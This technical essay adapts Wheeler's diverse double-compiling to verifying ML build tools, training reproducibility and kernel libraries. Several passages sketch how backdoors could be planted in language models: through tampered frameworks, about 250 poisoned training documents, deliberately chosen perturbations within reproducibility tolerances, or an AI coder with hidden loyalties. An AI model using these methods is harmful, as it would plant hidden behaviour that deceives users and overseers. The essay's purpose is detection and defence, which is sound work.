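Wheeler wrote about compilers, but he defined an executable broadly enough to include one that runs on a simulated machine. By his definitions, a training framework can count as a compiler because it turns a training recipe into weights, which the serving software then runs.

| Symbol | For a compiler | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| cA | The suspect executable | The released weights |
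| sA | The suspect's source code | The training recipe: code, data, order of the data, settings and random seed |
| cP | The parent's executable | The framework and kernel library that the developers ran |
| sP | The parent's source code | The source code of that framework and library |
| cT | The trusted compiler | A trusted ordinary compiler, for example for C++ |

The tester then takes three steps:

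1. Compile the framework's source code with the trusted compiler: stage1 = compile(sP, cT).
2. Train a model from the recipe with this new copy of the framework: stage2 = compile(sA, stage1).
3. Check whether stage2 = cA, bit for bit.

Wheeler counts a library as part of the compiler if it runs during compilation, and as part of the source code if the compiler only reads it. By the same rule, the kernel library is part of the framework because it runs during training, and the training data are part of the recipe because the framework only reads them.

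If a tampered C++ compiler had altered the loss calculation in the developers' framework, the trusted compiler would build a framework without the change. Stage2 would then lack the backdoor, and the comparison would correctly fail. Tampering that changed the order of the data or the random numbers would also cause a mismatch.

Wheeler's central proof also applies to machine-learning models. If the weights match, they are the ones the recipe produces, provided that the trusted compiler translates the framework accurately and the framework's source code describes a program that follows the recipe. His other proof, that untampered tools always produce a match, requires the parent (here, the framework) to be deterministic and portable, meaning that it gives the same output every time, whichever untampered compiler translated it. Ordinary frameworks don't meet this condition, so an untampered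 model would almost certainly fail the test.

Many chips can compute a × b + c either with one instruction that rounds once or with two that each round. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 gives 0.0029 if the chip rounds only at the end, but 0 if it first rounds the product from 1.5129 to 1.51. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues point out in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that compilers choose between the two methods differently for different chips. When DDC tests an ordinary compiler, the trusted compiler's choice of instructions affects how stage1 runs but not what it produces. In training, the choice changes the rounding and therefore the weights.

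### Why honest runs give different numbers

Thinking Machines found that a language model's calculations can give different results for the same question mainly because the number of requests that a server handles at once changes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. When the batch of requests is large, a kernel may give each sum to a single arithmetic unit, but when the batch is small, it may split the sum among several units to keep them busy, which changes the order of the additions. The differences rarely come from the unpredictable order in which a graphics chip's thousands of arithmetic units finish, although that is a common explanation. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one chip gave exactly the same result each time.

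Thinking Machines gave a model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". A tiny rounding difference had changed which of two almost equally likely tokens ranked first, and that could change everything after it.

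Changing the chip has a larger effect. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001 as part of a matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's A100 chip returns the correct sum, 0.0020, while its L40S returns 0. Both chips use units called Tensor Cores, and NVIDIA does not publish exactly how these round.

In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three language models on an A100, an L40S and an H100, with the same software and the same maths and science questions. For 31% to 100% of the questions, depending on the model and test, the text of the answer differed between at least two of the chips. They also cite *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), in which changing the type of chip, the number of chips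 and the batch size moved scores on a maths exam by up to 9% and the length of answers by up to 9,000 tokens.

Software also adds variation. Some tools time several versions of a kernel and keep the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues repeated such a search on the three chips, the search chose the same version on all three for only three of nine matrix sizes. Repeating the search on a single chip changed the choice for one of the nine. According to *EigenAI* (2026), NVIDIA's cuBLAS guarantees repeatable results only on identical chips with the same version of the toolkit. The EigenAI system therefore requires anyone checking a result to use the same type of chip as the original run. This makes the results match but removes some of the diversity that DDC relies on.

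Testers can also overlook an input. Llama 3.2, one of the models Cooper and colleagues used, normally receives the current date in its instructions. When a series of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of the answers differed for that reason alone. Wheeler's regeneration check is meant to catch problems like this.

The differences build up during training because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained an image classifier and the small language model GPT-2 on three types of NVIDIA chip. Repeated runs on one type gave identical weights, but runs on different types drifted further and further apart, even with the same software version, random seed and settings for repeatable arithmetic.

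### Closed libraries and the cost of a second run

The tester needs the source code of everything in sP, but cuBLAS is closed. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of routines for neural networks, is closed too. A tester could also use the closed library in the rebuild, but any tampering in it would affect both sets of weights, and the comparison could miss it, as DDC missed the tampered strip program. An open replacement would avoid this problem, but it would probably add numbers in a different order, so the weights wouldn't match.

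Training the model again costs far more than compiling the framework. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the second run would cost another $2.75 million. The regeneration check, which repeats the training with the original tools, would cost the same amount again. These figures assume that training runs at normal speed, but most methods that make it exactly repeatable slow it down.

### Converting, quantizing and training

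Training is the hardest case, but a tester can apply the same steps to a converter or quantizer, with the tool's source code as sP and the checkpoint and settings as sA.

| Job | What the tester must know | Cost of repeating it | Should honest tools match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting | The checkpoint and the two file formats | Low | Yes, for every weight |
| Quantizing | The checkpoint, the exact method and settings, and any calibration data | Low compared with training | Only if all of these are fixed, and sometimes the order of additions too |
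| Training | The whole recipe | Up to millions of dollars | Not with ordinary tools |

A converter that only renames and rearranges weights does no arithmetic, so it rounds nothing. If it also shortens 32-bit numbers to 16 bits, it rounds each number separately, and two converters that follow the same rounding rule will produce the same numbers. The files may still differ in a date or a version name, much as one unused byte made the Tiny C Compiler fail Wheeler's comparison. The tester can set these fields to the same values in both builds.

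Simple quantizers are nearly as easy to check. The largest weight in a block sets the spacing of the stored values, and it is the same regardless of the order in which the program reads the weights. But two untampered programs can store different values for the same weight if one divides by the spacing and the other multiplies by its reciprocal, because the two calculations can round differently.

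More advanced quantizers run the model on sample texts, known as calibration data, to find which weights matter most. This involves long sums, so the results can vary between chips. The tester would need the same texts in the same order, and would probably also have to fix the order of the additions. Quantizing takes much less time than training, so even a very slow method would do.

A match at this stage clears the converter or quantizer, but not the checkpoint.

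### Fixing the order of the arithmetic

Greater precision makes differences rarer but doesn't remove them. The LayerCast method calculates in 32 bits instead of 16, and Cooper and colleagues found that it cut the share of differing answers to about 0.5% or less. But the model's internal scores still differed at more than 95% of positions. They also found that the number of changed tokens falls roughly in proportion to the rounding error, so ten times the precision gives about a tenth as many changes, and only exact arithmetic would eliminate them.

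The alternative is to make every kernel add in a fixed order. Thinking Machines wrote kernels that use the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman then came out identical. With these kernels, a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used serving program, adopted them. Hatta's *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown in SGLang at about 34%. A different chip or software version can still change the result.

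Several months before Thinking Machines published its kernels, Arun and colleagues had fixed the order of additions across different chips with a library called RepOps, which builds on the approach of Microsoft's RepDL. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum. RepOps lets the chip calculate many entries at once, in any order, but adds the products within each entry in a fixed sequence. The first version handled only 32-bit numbers and a single chip at each site, so it could not be used for most large training runs.

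Cooper and colleagues fixed the order only in a model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. These layers' outputs were bit-for-bit identical on all three chips, and the models ran up to 3.1 times as fast as with LayerCast. Because attention still used ordinary kernels, the models' scores were identical at 98.4% of positions between the A100 and L40S, but at only 9.6% when one of the chips was the H100. A single operation without a fixed order is enough to cause a mismatch in DDC.

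Another approach is to use integers instead of floating-point numbers, because adding integers gives the same total in any order as long as the total doesn't overflow. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results from a small language model on an Apple processor and an AMD one. A tester can use integer arithmetic to check how a model answers, but not to reproduce weights trained in floating point.

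### A training run that anyone can repeat

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn used a newer version of RepOps to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. An auditor can repeat any step of its training on an NVIDIA chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip and get the same bits.

Besides fixing the order of additions, RepOps always rounds after a multiplication and again after the addition that follows it. It treats numbers extremely close to zero as zero, because Apple's graphics chips do so. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how the chips divide the work. The seed similarly determines the order of the training data, however many machines take part.

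The team published the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. The training covered 400 billion tokens in roughly 85,000 steps. At the speed the team measured, one H100 would take about 15 minutes per step. A single auditor is unlikely to repeat every step, so the plan is for many people to check different ones.

Training with RepOps was about five times slower than with ordinary PyTorch, even though much of the work used 8-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit arithmetic, which Olmo 3 used, RepOps was almost nine times slower than PyTorch on the same six machines. If those ratios held for the larger Olmo 3, a repeatable run would cost between $14 million and $24 million. The 8-bit model also learned slightly less well than a 16-bit PyTorch version trained on the same data.

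Open-1B meets Wheeler's requirement for a deterministic parent much better than an ordinary model does, but the audit is not yet DDC because auditors also use RepOps, which is proprietary. An auditor with an Apple laptop runs different machine code from Gensyn's cluster, so the audit would reveal tampering in the NVIDIA version alone. It would miss tampering in the source code that all the versions share, because that would affect both sides equally. For a full test, Gensyn would have to release that source code so that others could read it and compile it with a compiler of their choice.

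### Recording the rounding, or imitating the chip

Srivastava and colleagues dealt with the effects of the order of additions without changing the order itself. The trainer calculates in 64 bits and rounds to 32 after each layer, which removes most differences between chips. Occasionally, two chips' results fall on either side of the point where rounding switches from down to up. So the trainer logs the rounding direction whenever a result is close to such a point, and the auditor rounds the same way. With this log, training gave identical weights on all three types of chip.

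An auditor needed the log for only about 20 to 25 numbers per training step, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones, so the log has to cover many more. For GPT-2, the log took up about 20 megabytes per step. One pass through 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare, a tiny dataset by current standards, would produce about 40 gigabytes.

Badash and colleagues took a third approach and worked out how NVIDIA's Tensor Cores round. They gave the chips large numbers that cancel out, together with tiny ones. A tiny number is lost to rounding if the chip adds it to a large one first, but it remains in the result if the large numbers have already cancelled. The team used many such tests to work out the order of the additions, then wrote a program that imitates the chip on an ordinary processor. The program exactly reproduced matrix products of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers.

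This comes closest to what a DDC tester needs from a kernel library. The developers can keep their fast, closed library while the tester checks its results with an open program on another kind of processor. But the program covers only matrix multiplication, and imitating a chip is too slow to repeat a whole training run.

| Method | Source | What it repeats exactly | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
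| Kernels that ignore batch size | Thinking Machines | Answers, on the same chip and software | 62% more time |
| Fixed order of additions | Arun and colleagues | Training and answers on different NVIDIA chips | Training a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on an older T4 |
| Fixed order throughout a cluster | Donaghy and colleagues | Training, on several makes of chip | About five times as slow |
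| Rounding log | Srivastava and colleagues | Training on different NVIDIA chips | 20–40% more time for the trainer, 30–70% for the auditor, and storage |
| Imitation of the chip | Badash and colleagues | Matrix multiplication | Almost nothing for the original run, but a slow check |

The overhead of exact reproduction is falling in some settings. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports that an auditor exactly reproduced all 2,100 tested steps in the further training of models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The repeatable arithmetic made training take about 9% to 13% longer.

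### Finding the step where two runs diverge

A DDC tester who finds a mismatch still has to work out where the two builds diverged, and Wheeler took a long time to trace one mismatch in GCC. With billions of weights, all of which may differ by the end of training, it would be hopeless to look in the final files for the point where two training runs diverged.

Arun and colleagues designed Verde for a related problem. A client pays two companies to train the same model, they return different weights, and the client can't afford to repeat the training. Verde finds the cause in two stages:

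1. Both companies save hashes of their checkpoints at, say, 20 points. A referee finds the first point where the hashes differ. The companies repeat only the stretch before it, with more frequent checkpoints, and continue until they reach a single training step.
2. They list every operation in that step, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and, if necessary, calculates it again.

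With 20 checkpoints per round, each company has to repeat less than 6% of the training. The referee may have to compute only one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If at least one company is honest, the referee will accept the right weights.

In DDC, one company would be the developer with the original framework, and the other would be the tester with the rebuilt one. If a backdoor in the framework altered the loss, they could use Verde to find the loss calculation in the first affected step, where a person could examine it. This works only if both sides use bit-for-bit reproducible operations. Otherwise, their results would differ from the first step even without tampering. It also can't help if both sides use the same tampered library, because they would get the same wrong weights and have nothing to dispute.

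### Why being close is not enough

Accepting weights that are nearly the same is less expensive than requiring an exact match. Hatta proposes bit-for-bit reproducible builds for AI, but would allow a "reproducibility budget", with a stated tolerance and a statistical test, where exactness isn't feasible. This can catch a company that skipped half the training or substituted a smaller model, but it protects much less against someone who chooses the differences deliberately.

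Suppose a tester accepts every weight that lies within a small distance ε of the rebuilt one. Suppose also that changing any one of d weights by ε moves some output by gε. Ordinary rounding errors go in random directions and mostly cancel, so together they move the output by about gε√d. An attacker can choose changes that all push the output the same way, moving it by gεd, which is √d times as far. For a model with 7 billion weights, √d is about 84,000. Real weights are not equally influential, and their effects don't simply add up, but the calculation shows why changes no larger than ordinary rounding errors can move the output much further.

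A tester who compares only the final weights would also need a wide tolerance, because even untampered training runs on different chips produce differences that can build up over the whole run. Comparing after every step keeps the tolerance small, but an attacker can shift the weights by up to that amount at every step, always in the same direction.

Some practical evidence supports these concerns. An earlier scheme called proof-of-learning compares a trainer's saved weights with those from an approximate repeat of the training, and Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers forged such proofs. Chen and colleagues' compiler backdoor depended on differences smaller than a millionth. Badash and colleagues note that nobody has shown that tolerances remain safe when a dishonest provider exploits them.

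The rounding log also leaves a dishonest trainer some freedom, even though the auditor demands an exact match. A trainer who knows which chip the auditor will use and finds 20 numbers close to a rounding point can choose among 2²⁰, or about a million, slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a backdoor of the trainer's choice, because all of those models still come from the agreed data and settings. That seems plausible, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

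### What a match would prove

If the rebuilt weights match the released ones exactly, and the assumptions about the trusted compiler and the testing machine hold, then the recipe produces the released weights. This would rule out a backdoor that a tampered build tool added during training. It would also rule out undisclosed data, since extra examples would change the weights.

If a compiler's executable corresponds to its source code, a reviewer can learn what the executable does by reading the source. A training recipe specifies how to make a model's weights, but someone who reads all of it still can't predict how the model will answer every question. Donaghy and colleagues accept that their audit doesn't remove biases from a model, but they say an auditor can be certain which biases may be present. That claim is too strong, because an auditor who knows exactly which documents a model was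 trained on still can't tell everything it learned from them.

The published training data may also contain the attack. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model. If an attacker plants a backdoor this way in the published dataset, every honest rebuild will learn it too and match the original bit for bit. At 1,000 tokens each, 250 documents would make up less than a millionth of Open-1B's training data, so a reviewer who read samples would almost certainly miss them. Somebody who later noticed the backdoor could at least search the published data for its trigger, knowing that the model was trained on exactly that data.

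## How independent are different machine-learning tools from one another?

Two products with different names can share many internal parts. A second set of tools can't reveal tampering in a part that both sets use, such as a closed-source kernel library.

On an NVIDIA chip, PyTorch and JAX, Google's framework, do much of their calculation in the same software. This limits how well JAX can serve as a check on PyTorch, even though different people wrote the two frameworks and they work quite differently.

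### What the frameworks share

According to NVIDIA, when a researcher runs a Python calculation with JAX on the company's chips, JAX records the calculation as a series of operations and passes them to a model compiler called XLA. XLA generates code for some of the operations. For others it calls NVIDIA's libraries, such as cuBLAS for matrix multiplication, cuDNN for attention and NCCL for passing data between chips. JAX never calls these libraries itself, so a reviewer who reads only JAX's code could miss them. PyTorch also uses cuBLAS, cuDNN and NCCL.

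Different machine-learning compilers can also share the software that produces the final machine code. Many compilers translate a program into the language of LLVM, a common compiler framework, and leave LLVM to produce the machine code, according to OpenXLA's *XLA Terminology*. XLA does this for CPUs and GPUs, according to OpenXLA's *XLA architecture*. Triton, the compiler whose name an attacker used for the malicious PyTorch package in 2022, also uses LLVM this way. XLA uses Triton itself for some operations, as OpenXLA's *From HLO to Thunks* shows.

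For NVIDIA chips, LLVM produces only intermediate code, which NVIDIA's tool ptxas usually turns into the final machine code. JAX's *Installation* lists ptxas among the programs that JAX must find on the machine, and Triton needs it too. Like strip in the NixOS attack, ptxas processes the output of several compilers.

| Part | PyTorch on NVIDIA | JAX on NVIDIA | JAX on AMD | JAX on Google's TPU chips |
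|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | JAX | JAX | JAX |
| Model compiler | PyTorch's own, with Triton | XLA, with Triton | XLA | XLA |
| Code generator | LLVM, then ptxas | LLVM, then ptxas | LLVM | Google's libtpu package |
| Kernel libraries | cuBLAS, cuDNN | cuBLAS, cuDNN | AMD's ROCm | libtpu |
| Driver | NVIDIA's | NVIDIA's | AMD's | Google's |
| Main publishers of the packages | PyTorch project, NVIDIA | JAX team, NVIDIA | JAX team, AMD | JAX team, Google |

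A tester who switches from PyTorch to JAX on the same NVIDIA chip replaces the framework and much of the model compiler, but keeps the kernel libraries, ptxas and the driver. Switching to an AMD chip replaces these three as well. But PyTorch and JAX both rely on ROCm on AMD chips, so comparing the two frameworks there still leaves them with software in common.

A tester who keeps JAX and changes only the chip still uses the same main JAX package, which is the same Python code on every platform. The JAX team also supplies the ready-made executables that go with it, so a tampered build server could affect both the NVIDIA and TPU versions. Of the stacks in the table, PyTorch on an NVIDIA chip and JAX on a TPU have the least in common, but both still need Python, and testers normally install both with the package manager pip.

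How two stacks share a component also matters. If two projects each compile LLVM from source code on their own machines, tampering with one project's executable doesn't affect the other. A malicious change to LLVM's source code would affect both, but a reviewer could find it. cuBLAS is closed-source, and both frameworks can load the same executable, so tampering with that file could affect both. A tester who installs two different versions should still check which one is running, because JAX's documentation warns that a setting on the machine can override the installed NVIDIA libraries.

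Developers share these parts because rewriting them would take too much work. Lattner (2025) notes in *What about TVM, XLA, and AI compilers* that frameworks like PyTorch now have thousands of operations, too many for engineers to write and tune by hand for every chip. A new framework built without existing libraries would need years of work before it was fast enough to attract users.

### A worked estimate

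If two stacks each have a 1% chance of having been tampered with, and the causes are independent, the chance that both have been tampered with is 1% × 1% = 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose that a fifth of the cases come through a part that both stacks use. That part contributes 0.2%, and each stack's other parts contribute about 0.8%:

chance for both = 0.2% + (0.8% × 0.8%) ≈ 0.21%

This is about one in 480, roughly twenty times more than before. The table shows the same calculation for other shares and for a third stack that uses the same part.

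| Share of cases that come through the common part | Two stacks both tampered with | Three stacks all tampered with |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 0.21% | 0.20% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

Nobody has measured the real rates, so only the pattern is meaningful. Even if one in a hundred compromises comes through the shared component, the risk that both stacks are compromised doubles. If one in five do, adding a third stack with the same component barely lowers the risk, while replacing the component in one of the two stacks would bring the risk back down to about 0.01%.

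For DDC, the part the two stacks share matters even more than these figures suggest. If unrelated attackers tampered with the two stacks, they would almost certainly change the weights in different ways, and the comparison would show a mismatch. Nearly all the tampering that DDC misses would therefore come through the shared part.

### People with access to both stacks

An insider can tamper with two stacks that have no software in common. For example, an engineer who maintains a company's build machines might be able to alter both its PyTorch and its JAX installations. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* also allows for an attacker who makes an authorised update instead of breaking in. If insiders with access to both stacks accounted for another 0.1 percentage points of each stack's 1% chance of being tampered with, the chance that both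 were tampered with would rise from 0.21% to about 0.3%.

An insider who tampers with two tools can try to make both changes have the same effect, unlike two unrelated attackers. Wheeler's advice to choose the trusted compiler late and keep the choice secret is little help if the insider is one of the people choosing.

When Wheeler used Intel's compiler to check GCC, he argued that an attacker would have had to compromise the processes of two separate organisations. A company that checks its model on a second stack of its own doesn't have that protection. To get it, the company would need another organisation to run the test with its own staff and machines.

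### Programs that fail together

Programs can also fail together when they share neither code nor authors. In the 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the programs' outputs decides the result. Estimates of its benefits assumed that the programs would fail independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

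In one experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and was then run on a million more. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two of the tests eight programs failed at once.

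Students at the two universities made some of the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give the wrong answer in close cases because of rounding. More than one program tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking only for an angle of zero, though the angle can also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working independently make mistakes in the same places.

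AI programmers also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated an earlier experiment with 48 programs that AI agents had written in Pascal, Python and Rust. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages gave little protection. Of the 146 pairs in which the programs were in different languages and both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

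Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million tests, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and two better programs can usually outvote it, so the averages make voting look more useful than it would be among programs of similar quality.

### Why Wheeler thinks DDC is different

Wheeler argues in his dissertation that the 1986 experiment doesn't defeat DDC. The students' programs shared accidental mistakes, whereas DDC is meant to detect deliberate, self-copying tampering. Nobody is likely to write the same backdoor into an unrelated compiler by accident. The students' programs also had to agree on a million inputs, but in DDC the only inputs that matter are the two pieces of source code, sP and sA.

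Wheeler accepts one exception. Both compilers could happen to mistranslate that source code in the same way, and DDC would then report a match even though the executable didn't correspond to its source. He expects this to be rare, because developers of mature compilers test them on large collections of programs that usually include the compiler itself. Such a coincidence also wouldn't be an attack, which is what DDC is meant to find.

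His point about accidents also applies to AI tools, but whether his point about inputs applies depends on what the tester compares. If the tester rebuilds a quantizer with another C++ compiler and runs it on one particular checkpoint, that checkpoint is the only input that matters, and the point holds. If the tester instead runs a model through two different model compilers and compares the answers, there are endless possible inputs, as in the 1986 experiment, and the tester doesn't know which of them could trigger a backdoor. Agreement can also be misleading when nobody has tampered with the compilers, because a crafted checkpoint can turn harmful with several of them.

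Wheeler's argument also depends on good reasons to trust the second compiler, and some of his reasons are weaker for AI tools. He thought Intel's compiler was unlikely to contain much of GCC because GCC's licence made it illegal for Intel to copy the code into a proprietary product. The licences of LLVM, XLA, Triton and PyTorch allow this, so a closed tool may contain the same code as an open one. Intel has since replaced the compiler Wheeler used with one built on LLVM.

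He also recommends using a trusted compiler much older than the suspect, if the tester can show that the copy is that old. Whoever wrote that compiler could hardly have planned an attack on a program that didn't exist yet. By the same reasoning, a kernel library older than a model's design is unlikely to contain a trigger for that model. However, old libraries don't support new chips, and frameworks stop supporting old software. For example, JAX's packages for the latest version of NVIDIA's platform normally require driver version 580 or newer.

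### Testing tools against each other

Compiler developers already find ordinary bugs by comparing compilers, a method called differential testing. Csmith writes random C programs, and a tester compiles each one with two compilers and runs both executables. If they behave differently, at least one of the compilers probably has a bug. Regehr (2026), whose research group made Csmith and a similar tool called YARPGen, writes that each has helped find many hundreds of compiler bugs.

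The method is harder to use on model compilers. Even untampered compilers rarely give results that match exactly, so a tester has to accept some difference in scores, which an attacker can exploit.

Agreement between two tools doesn't prove that they are right. Knight and Leveson criticised engineers who wanted to test safety-critical software by running two versions and accepting any result both versions agreed on, since a shared fault would go unnoticed. PyTorch and JAX could likewise agree on a wrong matrix product if both got it from cuBLAS.

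Random tests are unlikely to find a backdoor with a rare trigger. Each of Regehr's overnight runs used about 200,000 programs. ImpNet's text trigger was one of about 4.8 million combinations, so even if every test contained a random combination of the right type, 200,000 tests would have only about a 4% chance of including the trigger. A random program generator would also almost never write the exact line that activated the backdoor in Thompson's compiler.

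DDC avoids this problem because a trusting-trust attack has to react to the compiler's own source code, which gives the tester an input that must trigger the tampering. AI tools don't build themselves, so they have no such input, but a tester worried about one particular model can use that model. If a quantizer tampers with a certain checkpoint every time it processes it, quantizing that checkpoint again will trigger the tampering.

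Random testing is still worth doing, because an attacker can exploit an accidental bug in an honest tool, as the sudo demonstration showed.

### Compilers written by AI

AI has made an independent second compiler cheaper to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun to generate many versions of the same program now that language models have made this cheap. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude wrote a C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler is about 100,000 lines long, can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

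Nobody appears to have used it for DDC yet, but it has some of the qualities a tester would want. It produces slow code, which doesn't matter for DDC. As Wheeler suggested, an organisation could also have its own compiler written and keep it secret. This would now cost a small fraction of what a team of programmers would.

The new compiler's independence from GCC is harder to judge. Claude had no internet access during the project, but it had probably seen the source code of GCC and other compilers in training. That isn't a serious worry for trusting-trust attacks, because the tampering doesn't appear in the source code and so a model can't learn it there. Carlini also used GCC as a reference. When the agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, he had GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler the rest, so that a failure showed which files to examine. The agents were therefore trying to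 match GCC's visible behaviour, but they couldn't have copied a backdoor that none of the tests triggered.

The tools the new compiler depends on are a bigger problem. The compiler is written in Rust, so building it requires the Rust compiler, which uses LLVM. Its own assembler and linker were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. If a tester also used GCC's assembler and linker while checking GCC, tampering in either one could affect both sides of the comparison.

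Someone also needs good reasons to trust the compiler's source code. Willison quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, that calls the compiler "a competent textbook implementation". But Regehr, who worked on the compiler's bugs, writes that he doesn't want to understand its code. The code is a hundred thousand lines long, which is a lot to read, and a model with a hidden loyalty could have put something malicious in it. Simple compilers like pnut are easier to inspect.

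In its first random tests, the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 generated by YARPGen. Regehr then had OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding agent, fix 11 bugs. Overnight runs of about 200,000 tests with each tool found no more. In DDC, bugs like these would be more likely to cause a false alarm than to hide an attack.

Regehr describes most of the bugs as mistakes someone might make after reading the C standard carelessly. Many involved confusing signed and unsigned numbers. The Tiny C Compiler's bug with negative numbers was similar. Handling signed and unsigned numbers may be another difficult area where programmers, whether people or AI models, tend to make the same mistakes.

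Compilers written by the same model would be more likely to share mistakes. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and combined the solutions by majority vote. Groups of three solutions achieved 43% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, but only 27% when the same model had written all three. Changing the programming language or the prompt made much less difference than changing the model. The solutions were also more likely to fail together on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values, where an attacker would look for a bug to exploit.

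A tester would therefore do better to get compilers from several companies' models than to ask one model for several compilers. This also protects against an attacker who has tampered with one of the models.

A more basic limitation of Carlini's compiler is that it compiles only C, while PyTorch and XLA are written largely in C++. It might be able to check the Tiny C Compiler or an old version of GCC, and a tester could then build up from that to a modern C++ compiler step by step. Carlini used Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer the strongest model available, so a newer one might be able to write a C++ compiler directly.

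Even a perfect C++ compiler can't rebuild cuBLAS without its source code. AI models could write replacement kernel libraries, and a tester could compare the libraries' outputs bit for bit if they all added numbers in the same fixed order, as RepOps does.

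## Can a tool's output be checked without a second toolchain?

A tester who can't rebuild cuBLAS can still check the numbers it returns. Checking a result is often much easier than producing it. For instance, finding the prime factors of a large number can take years, but anyone can multiply them to check the answer. A tester who checks every result can rely on those that pass, even if the tool that produced them has been tampered with.

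### Freivalds' test

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the computation in a language model, and its results can be checked with unusually little computation, using a method the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. If a kernel library multiplies two matrices, A and B, and returns C, the tester picks a random column of numbers, r, and compares A(Br) with Cr, which always match if C is correct.

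In this example, a tampered library has returned C instead of the correct product AB:

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    AB = | 19  22 |    C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |        | 44  49 |
```

If r contains only zeros and ones, there are four possible tests:

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 44) | Caught |
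| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 49) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 93) | Missed |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |

The vector (1, 1) misses the tampering because the errors in the bottom row, +1 and −1, cancel. If any entry of C is wrong, then whatever the tester picks for the rest of r, at most one value in the matching position makes the errors in that row cancel. If the tester draws each number in r from N equally likely values, the chance of missing the tampering is at most 1/N, and k independent tests reduce it to at most 1/Nᵏ. With zeros and ones, the chance that twenty tests all miss it is less than one in a million.

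Multiplying two n by n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications, while one test takes 3n². For n = 4,096, that is about 69 billion multiplications compared with 50 million. The saving depends on the test's use of chance. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent* (2026) compares this test with checks that must be right for every input. The number of arithmetic operations in such a check grows with the same power of n as the number needed to multiply the matrices.

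An attacker who knew r in advance could choose errors that cancel. The system in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore fixes the product C before it draws r. It also makes later steps use that same C, because a tampered tool could otherwise submit a correct product for checking and then pass on a different one. The random numbers shouldn't come from the suspect framework, since a tampered generator can pass statistical tests.

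### Checking a neural network while it runs

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) applies the test to neural networks in order to use a fast graphics chip without trusting it. The chip multiplies the matrices, and a program in a protected area of an Intel processor checks each product. The protected program does the remaining work itself, about 1.5% of the computation in one image classifier.

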